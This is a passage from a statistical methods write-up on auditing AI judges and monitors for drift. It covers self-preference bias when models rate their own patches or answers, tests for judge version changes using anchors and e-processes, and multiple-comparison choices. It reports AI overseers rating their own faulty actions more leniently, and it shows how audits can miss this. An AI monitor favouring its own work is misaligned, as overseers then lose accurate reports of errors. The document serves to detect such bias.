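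Telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect. Average risk ratings for insecure patches usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias also largely disappeared when a model rated another model's work in the self-attributed formats. Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 in both formats when GPT-5's patches were presented as its own. This is evidence against the objection that a fresh conversation just makes models harsher, which should have produced an equally large gap for other models' patches.

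More reasoning before the rating did not reliably reduce the bias. The exchanges were short and simple, so it is unclear how large the bias would be after an agent has worked on its own for hours.

### A narrower cell than "self-assessment"

These results suggest that "self-assessment" is too broad a label for a cell. The bias is largest when the overseer produced the action itself, sees it as its own earlier work, and got it wrong. If an auditor built a test set from other models' actions and added a line to each prompt saying that the overseer wrote them, the set would fit the label but might trigger hardly any of the bias.

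Suppose that half of the 200 self-assessment cases in the worked audit are the overseer's own actions, and half are other models' actions with the overseer named as author. Half of each group are faulty, and the new version becomes more lenient only about its own faulty actions.

| Cases | Number | Flips toward leniency | Flips toward strictness | Shift | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own faulty actions | 50 | 15 | 3 | 24 points | 2.83 |
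| All other cases | 150 | 15 | 15 | 0 points | 0 |
| Whole cell | 200 | 30 | 18 | 6 points | 1.73 |

Averaging dilutes the shift again within the cell. A quarter of the cases moved by 24 points, so the cell as a whole moved by 6. A single test at the 5 percent level has 88 percent power on the 50 affected cases and 53 percent on the whole cell. A Bonferroni correction for 480 cells reduces the power on the whole cell to about 2 percent.

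The auditor could split every cell in the audit into four in the same way. This would add 1,440 tests and raise the Bonferroni threshold from 3.71 to 4.05, but power to find the shift would increase from 2 to 11 percent. That is still low, and an auditor who already suspects a shift in how the model judges its own faulty actions would do better to test those cases as a separate family.

If all 200 cases were other models' actions, there might be no shift to find, and adding more such cases would not help. Khullar and colleagues warn developers against the related mistake of setting a monitor's alarm threshold on a fixed collection of other models' work. The threshold would look right in testing but let through too many of the monitor's own errors in deployment.

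Other models' actions can sometimes be useful as a test. Khullar and colleagues also used 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake virus warnings, in which none of the rated actions came from the models being tested. Some ratings still shifted noticeably when the action was presented as the model's own. On essays that the tested models had not written, average harm ratings moved in one direction for three models and in the opposite direction for seven, by up to 2.4 points. An auditor who averaged these shifts across models would underestimate their size, because opposite shifts partly cancel.

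### Equally wrong answers as a control

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and treat a judge's general weakness as self-preference. Researchers often measure self-preference by showing a judge its own answer next to a rival's better one and counting how often it picks its own. But a judge that got a question wrong may also be bad at recognising the right answer. If it picks more or less at random on such questions, it will choose its own answer about half the time, even with no bias toward its own answers.

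Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this:

1. They took the questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than the rival's. For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions they could check this directly; for most open-ended tasks they relied on other AI models.
2. They recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer, averaging over both orders of presentation.
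3. They replaced the judge's answer with one from a different model that had also lost to the same rival, and recorded the probability again. If several models qualified, they averaged the results.
4. They subtracted the second probability from the first.

The result is the extra support that the judge gives to its own wrong answer. A paired t-test then checks whether the average over all N questions is above zero:

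t = average difference / √(variance of the differences / N)

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5 percent of the time and for other models' wrong answers 35.2 percent of the time, so almost none of its apparent self-preference came from having written the answers. Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0 percent of the time and for other models' 42.7 percent, a bias of 19.3 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, controlling for votes for other models' wrong answers removed 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the older method would have measured.

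Roytburg and colleagues' main results consist of 54 tests, one for each pairing of a judge and a dataset. Of these, 28 are significant at the 5 percent level. They describe no correction for the number of tests. At the same level, Bonferroni's correction would keep 19 of the 28 based on their published p-values, and Holm's procedure would keep 21. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure would keep all 28, because the largest of the 28 p-values is 0.022 and the threshold at that rank is 0.026.

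The finding that some judges favour themselves therefore holds after correction for multiple comparisons. Some individual results are less secure, such as Gemma 2 27B's 8.4-point bias on programming problems (p = 0.012).

The judges behind the 26 non-significant results may still be biased. Qwen 2.5 7B favoured itself by 9.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, but with only 29 wrong answers, the p-value was 0.051. On translation, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias of only about 3 points, which was highly significant because there were 690 cases. Strong models make fewer mistakes, so the test has fewer cases and is less able to detect bias in the judges that people are most likely to use.

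The tests are also one-sided, so an auditor who read only the p-values would miss a judge's bias against its own output. GPT-3.5 was 22 points less likely to choose its own inferior news summaries than other models' inferior ones, yet its p-value was 1.000.

This criticism applies less to Khullar and colleagues' experiments. They compare two ratings of the same action by the same model, so a patch that is hard to judge is hard in both. Their comparison with other models' patches also controls for the effect of the format.

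### Self-preference on separate criteria

Many AI judges now grade answers against a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria, instead of choosing between two answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 such judges for self-preference. They measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it, and divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

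One of their benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, consists of programming problems. Each criterion was a software test, so the right verdict was never a matter of opinion. GPT-5 still had a ratio of about 20, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 17 to 25. It gave the right verdict 97 percent of the time, but a ratio can be very large even when both error rates are small.

GPT-5 is also a good programmer, so its mistakes may be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing only programs that all the judges, on average, found about equally hard to assess. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, so difficulty does not explain most of its bias. For another OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 6.0 overall to 1.1 in the hardest group, with a confidence interval that included 1, which fits Roytburg and colleagues' explanation well.

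The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because Pombal and colleagues resampled individual verdicts as if they were unrelated. LiveCodeBench supplied 5,685 tests but only 177 problems, and all the tests for one problem apply to the same program, so a judge that misreads the program may get many verdicts wrong at once. Pooling several verdicts on one case understates uncertainty in the same way.

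The bias was much smaller on IFEval, a benchmark of simple, checkable instructions such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two had confidence intervals that excluded 1. If the ratios were independent and equally likely to fall on either side of 1, at least eleven would land above it about 0.3 percent of the time. The ratios are not independent, because the judges assessed the same answers, but the pattern is still more convincing than any single ratio.

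The third benchmark, HealthBench, covers medical conversations and includes criteria that call for judgement. Relative to its usual strictness, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of more than 4 points out of 100. The two Llama 4 models were less likely to overrate themselves than to overrate unrelated models. (A vote among five of the judges served as the right answer here, so part of any bias they shared would not show up.)

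The bias on HealthBench also depended on the criterion. It was stronger for criteria that penalise an answer, and for those about communication or emergency referrals, than for those about accuracy. It was comparatively weak for criteria about following instructions.

### What Anthropic tests

Anthropic tests for self-preference before it releases a model. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told in the prompt that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that document, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, the older Haiku 4.5 had a measurable bias, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists an evaluation of "self-recognition bias" among its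 honesty tests.

The April test names the author in the prompt, the manipulation that had little effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. A score near zero is therefore reassuring about one kind of favouritism, but it is weak evidence of how the model would rate an action it had just taken in the same conversation.

A team that replaced Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.6 as its judge would probably see lower ratings for work labelled as Claude's, relative to other work. This drift toward strictness in one case type would be an improvement.

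### From bias to drift

All of these studies measure a bias at one point in time. A judge can be very biased and not drift at all, if the new version is exactly as biased as the old one. To find drift, the auditor has to measure the bias in both snapshots and compare the two. The bias is already a difference, between the judge's own work and a control, so the change in it is a difference of differences:

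drift in bias = (own, new − control, new) − (own, old − control, old)

The invented example below uses Roytburg and colleagues' control.

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for its own wrong answers | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Votes for other models' wrong answers | 35% | 50% | +15 points |
| Bias | 5 points | 5 points | 0 points |

The judge has become worse at spotting wrong answers, whoever wrote them. An auditor who looked only at the first row would instead report that it had become much more lenient toward itself. The team should still worry about the decline, but the two problems have different remedies.

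Each version's bias is an average of per-case differences, for example the Δ values from Khullar and colleagues' design. Let s be the standard deviation of those differences and n the number of cases. If the two versions judged different cases,

standard error = √(s²new / n_new + s²old / n_old)

If both versions judged the same cases, the auditor should first calculate the difference of differences for each case. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those values divided by √n. This standard error is smaller than the one from the first formula when both versions tend to show a large bias on the same cases.

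Suppose each version rates 200 of its own actions in both formats, and Δ has a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error is 0.14 points for one version's bias and 0.20 points for the change in bias between versions. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level has 80 percent power to detect a bias of 0.35 points or a change of 0.5 points. To detect a change of 0.2 points with the same power, the auditor would need about 1,240 actions from each version.

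Finding a significant bias in the new version but not in the old one does not show drift, because the difference between them may not be significant. In the same example, the old version might have a bias of 0.20 points (z = 1.4) and the new one 0.30 (z = 2.1). Only the second is significant, but the change is 0.10 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is no evidence of drift.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the control can be the other case types. The auditor takes the shift on the overseer's own actions and subtracts the shift on everything else:

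standard error = √(flip rate, own / n_own + flip rate, other / n_other)

This is accurate as long as the shifts are small. In the worked audit, the same overseer judged 39 other case types on the same criterion, which supplies 7,800 control cases. Using them as the control raises the standard error only from 0.030 to 0.0304 and lowers the power of a single test from 85 to 84 percent. With one other case type as the control, power would fall to about 60 percent.

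The control is worth that small loss of power. If a new version became 5 points more lenient on every case type, ordinary flip tests at the 5 percent level would flag about half of the 40 types. The difference of differences would flag only those where the overseer's judgments had shifted more than they did elsewhere.

This assumes that, without a special change, the two groups of cases would have moved by the same amount. Rating scales can break the assumption, because a patch that already has 9 points out of 10 cannot gain two more. Differences and ratios can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the old version wrongly passes 10 percent of its own failures and 5 percent of other models', and the new version passes 6 and 2 percent. The difference has fallen from 5 points to 4, but Pombal and colleagues' ratio has risen from 2 to 3. The auditor should therefore choose the measure before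 seeing the results. Differences usually suit an overseer in service better, since they are closer to the number of extra errors it lets through.

Frozen cases cause a problem specific to self-assessment. If the cases are the old version's actions, the new version is judging another model's work. Suppose both versions add one point when scoring their own actions and nothing when scoring anyone else's. On the frozen cases, the old version's scores are one point too high and the new version's are unbiased, so the auditor sees a shift toward strictness that did not happen. The same effect could hide a real shift toward leniency. The error may be smaller in practice, because related models may recognise some of each other's work.

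Each version of the model has to judge actions that it produced itself, ideally on the same set of tasks. But the two versions will make different numbers of mistakes, and this affects their average bias. Suppose both add 2 points to the scores of their own wrong patches and half a point to those of their correct ones. If the old version gets 60 percent of patches wrong, its average bias is 1.4 points. If the new version gets 30 percent wrong, its average bias is 0.95 points. The average falls by almost half a point even though the new version treats each kind of patch the same way the old one did.

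The auditor can correct for this by comparing wrong patches with wrong patches and correct ones with correct ones, and then averaging the two changes with fixed weights:

drift in bias = w × change on wrong patches + (1 − w) × change on correct patches

standard error = √(w² × SE²wrong + (1 − w)² × SE²correct)

In the example, both changes are zero, so the result is zero whatever the weights. An auditor who mainly fears that the overseer will approve its own errors can set w to 1 and test only the wrong patches. This avoids dilution from the correct patches but requires an independent way to tell which patches are wrong, such as software tests or human labels.

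The auditor also has to plan for this comparison before the old version becomes unavailable. Stored records of the old overseer's ordinary verdicts on its own actions contain only one of the two ratings. Without the other rating, which comes from a fresh conversation, nobody can work out how biased the old version was.

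## An automated judge replaced by a newer version

In the audits described so far, the auditor chooses when to compare two snapshots. But a provider can change a commercial AI judge without notice, so an auditor who relies on one has to monitor it continuously. Li built and tested a system for doing this. The system splits the product data by topic, which requires multiple comparisons, but pools the judge's anchors, which can dilute drift confined to a few case types.

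In this system, an AI judge scores a product's answers every day. When the average score falls, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. A team that guesses wrong may roll back a product that hasn't become worse or ignore a real decline.

To tell the two apart, Li uses an anchor set of 200 human-scored answers. After every fifth answer from the product, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor, and the auditor records the gap between that score and the human one. The anchors and their human scores never change, so changes in the product can't affect this gap, and a shift in the average gap means the judge has changed.

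Frozen anchors can go out of date if people's standards change, so someone has to relabel them periodically. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes Netflix's practice of labelling a fresh sample every week, which avoids this problem. With fresh samples, however, a drop in the judge's agreement with people may only mean that the new cases are harder.

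### A running bet against "no change"

Suppose the auditor starts with one unit of money and bets on each anchor score before seeing it. To test for leniency, the auditor bets that the gap will be above the original judge's average. Li first rescales the gap so that it lies between 0 and 1:

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

If q is the average of g for the original judge, each new anchor score multiplies the auditor's money by

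1 + λ(g − q)

where λ is the size of the bet. A second bet with the sign reversed tests for strictness. The auditor must choose λ before the score arrives and keep it small enough that the money can never fall below zero.

For example, let q be 0.5 and λ be 0.8. If the judge gives 0.75 to an anchor that people scored 0.5, then g is 0.625 and the money grows by 10 percent. If the judge scores the next anchor 0.25 below the human score, g is 0.375 and the money shrinks by 10 percent. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected amount stays at 1 however the auditor bets. If the judge has become more lenient, a sensible bet wins more than it loses, and the money tends to grow exponentially because the auditor reinvests all of it.

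The auditor's running total is an example of an e-process. Formally, this is a quantity that never becomes negative and whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most 1 whenever the auditor decides to stop. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, survey the theory. Its central result is an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939:

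probability that the money ever reaches c ≤ 1/c

Suppose the auditor plans to stop as soon as the money reaches c, which happens with probability p. That outcome alone contributes at least p × c to the expected amount at stopping. The expected amount cannot exceed the one unit the auditor started with, so p × c is at most 1.

Because the inequality covers all future checks together, an auditor who raises an alarm when the money reaches 10 has at most a 10 percent chance of ever raising a false one, even if they check the total after every anchor for years. The auditor can also stop early, or continue because the latest results look interesting, without weakening the guarantee.

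A badly chosen bet reduces power but does not cause extra false alarms, as long as the auditor sets the bet before seeing the score. Li sets λ to roughly the average past deviation from q divided by the average squared deviation, which approximates the bet that makes money grow fastest in the long run.

The guarantee limits which monitors can be used when monitoring goes on for a very long time. Many traditional monitors allow occasional false alarms, for example one in every 10,000 observations on average. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no monitor of this kind can also keep the family-wise error rate below 100 percent at every possible stopping time. Their proof is that if nothing ever changes, a false alarm will eventually come, and an auditor who waits for it will have only false alarms to report.

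They suggest limiting the error in proportion to the expected monitoring time instead. One way is, in effect, to start a new bet at every observation and add up the money from all of them. If a change comes after years of stability, the newest bets have no earlier losses to win back, as a single old bet might. This is probably the better choice for an auditor who plans to monitor for years and can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

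### Testing again and again at the 5 percent level

Li compared the e-process with the common practice of running a new z-test on the most recent scores after every anchor. The experiments used HelpSteer2, a dataset of assistants' answers, and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items and therefore about 240 anchor scores.

The z-test's false alarm rate was 75 percent on HelpSteer2 and 67 percent on TL;DR. The e-process raised a false alarm in 3 percent of streams on each dataset, below its permitted 10 percent. Ramdas and colleagues trace warnings against this kind of repeated testing to the 1940s and cite a survey in which 56 percent of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

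Part of the repeated z-test's apparent speed comes from false alarms. In the HelpSteer2 streams where the judge changed after 300 items, 16 of the test's 60 alarms came before the change. The other 44 streams account for its detection rate of 73 percent, which was the same for every kind of change Li tried. The test therefore raised an alarm in every stream, and it missed a change only when it had already raised a false alarm.

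A more careful classical method, the Page–Hinkley test, adds up deviations from the baseline and raises an alarm when the sum moves past a threshold. Li set the threshold using 60 extra streams with no change. The test's false alarm rate was acceptable, at 8 percent on HelpSteer2 and 3 percent on TL;DR, but it detected a real change of judge version in only 8 percent of HelpSteer2 streams and 40 percent of TL;DR streams, compared with 97 and 83 percent for the e-process.

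### Split for the product, pooled for the judge

Li monitors the product on HelpSteer2 with a separate e-process for each of the 30 cells. A Bonferroni correction with a 10 percent error rate puts the threshold at 30/0.1 = 300. To save money, a cheap judge scores every answer, and an expensive judge scores a random sample to correct the cheap one's errors.

One experiment made the product less helpful only on creative writing, in a way the cheap judge could not detect. The table shows how often the split monitor and a monitor that pooled all topics detected the decline.

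| Decline in one topic | Answers the expensive judge scored | Pooled monitor | Split monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20% | 32% | 88% |
| Severe | 30% | 42% | 95% |
| Mild | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Mild | 30% | 0% | 73% |

When the expensive judge scored 10 percent of answers, the pooled monitor also missed the mild decline every time, and the split monitor missed it 98 percent of the time. Detecting a local change requires both a separate test of the affected cell and enough data in that cell.

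More data might not have helped the pooled monitor. Li ignores declines smaller than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, to allow for errors in the baseline. If the pooled monitor has the same allowance and the six topics are equally common, a drop of up to 0.30 in one topic lowers the overall average by no more than 0.05. The pooled monitor would then classify the product as healthy however long it ran.

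Li runs ten e-processes on the pooled anchors, one for each criterion and direction, with a threshold of 10/0.1 = 100. Li justifies pooling on the grounds that judge drift is "plausibly global", and lists separate anchors for each topic as future work.

Li concedes that none of the experiments measured how much power pooling loses when a judge has changed on only one topic. Li repeated the main simulation for 28 combinations of topic and criterion on HelpSteer2, and the system detected the judge change at least 97 percent of the time in every combination. But the combinations differed only in where the product declined, and the judge became stricter on every topic in all of them.

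### Two real changes to a judge

Li also tested two real changes. In the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. In the second, the model stayed the same, but a new prompt reserved the top mark for flawless work and required the lower score when in doubt. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and criterion | Newer version | Stricter prompt |
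|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | +0.064 | −0.152 |
| HelpSteer2, correctness | −0.008 | −0.120 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | +0.022 | −0.092 |
| HelpSteer2, complexity | +0.050 | −0.043 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity | +0.072 | +0.025 |
| TL;DR, overall quality | +0.048 | −0.230 |
| TL;DR, accuracy | +0.031 | −0.097 |
| TL;DR, coverage | +0.071 | −0.193 |
| TL;DR, coherence | +0.037 | −0.134 |

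On HelpSteer2, one step on the judge's five-point scale equals 0.25, so the largest shift there was about three fifths of a step. The newer version's scores for correctness hardly moved and were, if anything, slightly lower, although Li describes it as uniformly more lenient. The stricter prompt lowered scores on every criterion except verbosity. Averaging the five HelpSteer2 criteria would have given a shift of −0.076, half the shift on helpfulness, so keeping them separate was worthwhile. Li does not give the shifts by topic, so these figures cannot show whether pooling the topics was harmless.

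How often the anchors revealed the newer version depended heavily on how many scores the auditor collected:

| Anchor set | Frequency | Detected on HelpSteer2 | Detected on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 anchors | Every 20th item | 7% | 7% |
| 150 anchors | Every 8th item | 62% | 38% |
| 200 anchors | Every 5th item | 100% | 83% |

With the largest set, the median delay was about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or 100 to 111 anchor scores. (The figure of 100 percent becomes 97 in Li's comparison with the classical tests, probably because two alarms came before the change and count there as misses.)

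The stricter prompt was easier to detect, with median delays of 370 and 205 items, but harder to attribute. A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product monitor may raise an alarm first and lead the team to investigate the wrong problem. Li's rule therefore attributes the problem to the judge if the anchors raise an alarm before the product monitor does or within a set number of items after it. With a window of 300 items, the rule correctly identified the judge in 110 of 120 streams on HelpSteer2 and in all 120 on TL;DR. In half of these streams the product had also declined, but the rule identifies only the judge because the team can't trust the product scores until it has checked the judge.

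### Do new versions change on everything at once?

The evidence from other real upgrades is mostly against the assumption behind pooling, that judges drift on all topics together.

Yang and colleagues measured how often judges agreed with human labels on four datasets. Their largest replacement, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, had very different effects:

| Dataset | Cases | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Change |
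|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, with answers chosen to mislead judges | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | +21.5 points |
| Chatbot Arena, with users' preferences | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | +6.3 points |
| PandaLM, with general instructions | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | −1.0 points |
| Judge's Verdict, with technical questions | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | −6.5 points |

The two declines could be due to chance, but the unevenness almost certainly is not. The gain on LLMBar exceeds the gain on Chatbot Arena by 15 points. A rough calculation that ignores the pairing gives this difference a standard error of under 4 points, so z is about 4.

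The smaller steps were uneven too. Both gains that remained significant after correction came from the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one on LLMBar and one on Chatbot Arena. None of the nine comparisons between successive releases of another model, MiniMax, was significant, even before correction. These comparisons measure accuracy, and a judge can reverse many verdicts yet be right just as often, so the flat results on PandaLM do not mean the verdicts stayed the same. An upgrade to a model nearly 20 times as large is also a much bigger change than most silent updates.

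Zhang and Yang studied replacements that are closer to routine updates. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of research proposals the same score as version 3.1 had. On code reviews, version 3.2 was much more lenient than 3.1 but could still distinguish good code from bad. A newer Qwen judge was more lenient than its predecessor on proposals, by a third of a standard deviation, and showed no clear shift on code. An auditor who checked either judge on only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other task.

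Zhang and Yang's results for their newer Gemma judge show that the choice of groups matters as much as the decision to split. The newer judge was stricter than its predecessor by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the strongest. Overall, it was stricter by 0.11. When Zhang and Yang grouped the proposals by year of submission, it was stricter in all five years, by between 0.02 and 0.35. An auditor who had split the proposals only by year would have found a slightly stricter judge and missed that it was more lenient on the middle and strongest thirds.

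Anchors can also be unrepresentative. On 48 anchor proposals, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations, but the shift was 0.73 on a larger pool of 220. For the Gemma judge, the anchors overstated the shift, giving 0.30 compared with 0.11 on the pool.

In the most extreme example, from *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT scored the same saved Gemini outputs under three versions of the judge, and the average score went from 0 to 8 to 10 out of 10. There were only eight outputs, so the result shows how large a shift can be but gives little evidence of how often such shifts occur.

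### What splitting the anchors would do

How much Li would gain or lose by splitting the anchors by topic depends on how high the threshold is and how quickly the auditor's money grows. Since the money grows by multiplication, it is easiest to work with logarithms.

With five criteria, two directions and a 10 percent error rate, the pooled anchors require 10 e-processes, each with a threshold of 100 (ln 100 = 4.61). Splitting the anchors into six topics increases the number of e-processes to 60 and the threshold to 600 (ln 600 = 6.40). The auditor therefore needs 39 percent more evidence, measured on the log scale, to run six times as many tests.

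Now suppose that the judge's average gap has shifted by δ and that individual gaps have a standard deviation of σ. For a small bet of size λ, the logarithm of the money grows on average by about

λδ − λ²σ²/2

per anchor score. The best bet is λ = δ/σ², which gives

growth per score = δ²/(2σ²)

Growth depends on the square of the shift, so halving the shift makes the evidence accumulate four times more slowly.

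If the judge has changed on only one topic, the pooled average moves by δ/6, and the pooled evidence grows by (δ/6)²/(2σ²) = δ²/(72σ²) per score. With split anchors, the full shift δ appears in the e-process for the affected topic, but that e-process receives only one score in six. Its evidence therefore grows by (1/6) × δ²/(2σ²) = δ²/(12σ²) per score collected across all topics, six times faster than the pooled evidence.

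If the judge has changed by δ on every topic, the pooled evidence grows by δ²/(2σ²) per score. Each split e-process still grows by δ²/(12σ²) because it uses only a sixth of the scores, so it is now six times slower than the pooled one.

The waiting time is the threshold divided by the growth rate. After accounting for its higher threshold, splitting detects a change in one topic 4.3 times faster but takes 8.3 times as long to detect a change in all six topics. The two designs are about equally fast when two topics have shifted.

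### Running both

The auditor can run both the pooled and the split e-processes on the same anchor scores, giving each half of the error budget. This doubles the pooled threshold from 100 to 200 and the split threshold from 600 to 1,200. On a log scale, both rise by ln 2 = 0.69, so the pooled test needs 15 percent more evidence and the split test 11 percent more.

The table shows roughly how many anchor scores each design would need to detect a shift of 0.10, assuming individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.25.

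| Design | Shift in one topic | Shift in all six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled anchors | 2,070 | 58 |
| Split anchors | 480 | 480 |
| Both, with half the error budget each | 530 | 66 |

Running both is never the fastest option, but it is close to the fastest in each column and needs no additional calls to the judge. Finding the local shift is still slow. At one anchor for every five items, 530 scores take 2,650 items, more than twice the length of Li's streams.

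These figures rest on several approximations:

- The shift is small compared with the spread of individual gaps.
- The six topics have equal numbers of anchors, the same baseline gap and the same spread.
- The auditor knows the best bet from the start. In practice it has to be learned from the scores, and each split e-process has only a sixth of them to learn from.
- Money grows at its average rate. In reality, chance makes some alarms come earlier and others later. When every topic has shifted, the first of six split e-processes to reach the threshold raises the alarm, so splitting is somewhat less slow than the table suggests.

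The absolute numbers are therefore less reliable than the comparison between designs. With the same spread of 0.25, the formula predicts that the pooled anchors would need about 110 scores to detect the newer version on HelpSteer2 and 25 to detect the stricter prompt. Li's median delays correspond to about 100 and 74 scores.

Research on monitoring many data streams at once supports running two detectors. In *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, Halme and Koivunen (2026) simulated 100 streams in which 1, 25, 50 or all 100 changed. Methods designed for rare changes detected the change fastest when one stream had changed, but lost this advantage as more streams changed. Halme and Koivunen suggest running a detector designed for rare changes in parallel with one that isn't, but leave analysis of such combinations to future work.

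The auditor can also average the e-processes, which never raises an alarm later than the Bonferroni correction. As Ramdas and colleagues explain, the average of several e-processes is itself an e-process, even if they depend on one another, provided that the auditor fixes the weights in advance. The auditor can average the money from all 60 split bets and raise an alarm when the average reaches 10. If one bet has reached the Bonferroni threshold of 600, the average is already at least 600/60 = 10. The average can reach 10 earlier if several bets have each made a moderate profit. However, the error guarantee covers only the claim that something has changed. The auditor can look first at the topic with the most money, but has no error guarantee for that topic.

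The calculation leaves out one problem with splitting by topic. Two hundred anchors provide only about 33 per topic, and the judge scores the same 33 repeatedly. Suppose a new version moves scores on individual anchors up or down by about 0.2 at random, with no general tendency. The average over 200 anchors would typically move by 0.014, but the average over 33 would move by 0.035. Because the average for those particular anchors really has changed, the e-process will sooner or later raise an alarm about a topic on which the judge is no stricter or more lenient overall. Scoring more often only brings that alarm forward, so the auditor needs more anchors in each topic.

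A similar error can arise even if the judge stays the same. Li calculates the baseline from one stored score per anchor, and the simulations replay those scores, so the unchanged judge always repeats itself exactly. A live judge's scores usually vary from run to run. If they vary by 0.1, a baseline from 33 single scores will typically be wrong by about 0.017, and an e-process that runs long enough will detect that error as drift. To prevent this, the auditor can have the original judge score every anchor several times before monitoring begins, or ignore very small shifts, as Li does for the product.

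The auditor can also group the same anchors by quality, which takes no extra labelling because every anchor already has a human score. This grouping would have exposed the reversal in Zhang and Yang's Gemma judge. By the growth formula, which is less accurate for shifts this large, evidence from the weakest third of proposals alone would have accumulated about 18 times faster than the pooled evidence. If the pooled anchors, the six topics and the three quality groups each received a third of the error budget, the log thresholds would be 5.70 for the pooled test, 7.50 for each topic and 6.80 for each quality group. The pooled test would then need 24 percent more evidence than it does alone, and the topic tests 17 percent more.

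## A brain-imaging study analysed whole and in halves

An auditor who splits a set of tests by topic or by quality, or leaves it whole, is choosing which results to judge together. *Simultaneous inference* (Efron, 2008) showed how much this choice can matter, using brain scans of twelve children, six with dyslexia and six without. The scans measured how fluid diffuses through the brain at 15,443 points, called voxels, and each voxel has a z value for the difference between the two groups. If the groups do not differ at a voxel, its z should follow the normal curve, as it does in an unchanged cell of the worked audit.

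Efron applied Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure at a false discovery rate of 10 percent, first to the whole brain and then to the front and back halves separately.

| Analysis | Threshold for z | Voxels found in the front half | Voxels found in the back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 3.02 | 189 | 9 |
| Halves separately | 2.69 in front, none in back | 281 | 0 |

The separate analyses added 92 voxels at the front and removed all nine at the back, although the data and the error rate were the same.

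### Why the answers differ

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure in effect estimates what share of the voxels above a threshold are false alarms. It takes the number of voxels expected to exceed the threshold by chance and divides it by the number that actually do. By chance, 0.126 percent of z values would exceed 3.02, which is about 19.5 of the 15,443 voxels. In the study 198 voxels did, so the estimated share of false alarms is just under 10 percent.

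Each half has about 7,700 voxels, of which about ten would be expected to pass the threshold by chance. In the front half, 189 passed, so the estimated share of false alarms is about 5 percent. In the back half only nine passed, so there is no sign that any of them is real. The 10 percent figure for the whole brain averages these two very different situations. In the front half alone, the threshold can fall to 2.69 before the estimated share of false alarms reaches 10 percent.

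This calculation assumes that z averages zero wherever the children do not differ. Efron had reason to doubt that, because the bulk of the z values were about 0.35 lower in the back half than in the front half. When he fitted a separate normal curve to the central z values of each half, the estimated error rates at high z values were only about 6 percent lower for the front half than for the whole brain. The front half had more high values mostly because its background level was higher.

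The extreme case was a band of 1,956 voxels in the front half, where most of the 198 discoveries lay. All the z values there were high. When Efron judged the band against its own background, no voxel was significant. The scanner may have been biased there, or the children may have differed throughout the band, but either way, the voxels with the largest z values don't deserve special attention.

A drift auditor who makes the same adjustment can hide the drift. If all twelve self-assessment cells shift by 8 points, a background fitted to those twelve will be centred on z = 2.67, and none of them will stand out. To find out whether an overseer has changed at all, the auditor should compare z with zero. That is safer in an audit than in brain imaging, because noise on frozen cases produces equal numbers of flips in each direction. A background fitted to the other case types can show whether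 the overseer has changed more on self-assessments than elsewhere.

### The probability that one result is noise

The false discovery rate describes a whole list of alarms. A cell that barely makes the list is more likely to be noise than the cell at the top. The local false discovery rate is the probability that a cell with a particular z has not changed:

fdr(z) = p₀ × f₀(z) / f(z)

Here p₀ is the share of cells that have not changed, f₀(z) is how common that z is among unchanged cells, and f(z) is how common it is among all cells.

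Efron derived a correction for a subgroup A from Bayes' theorem:

fdr in A = fdr overall × (A's share of unchanged cells with that z) / (A's share of all cells with that z)

If a subgroup has more high z values than its share of the noise can explain, those values are more likely to reflect real effects.

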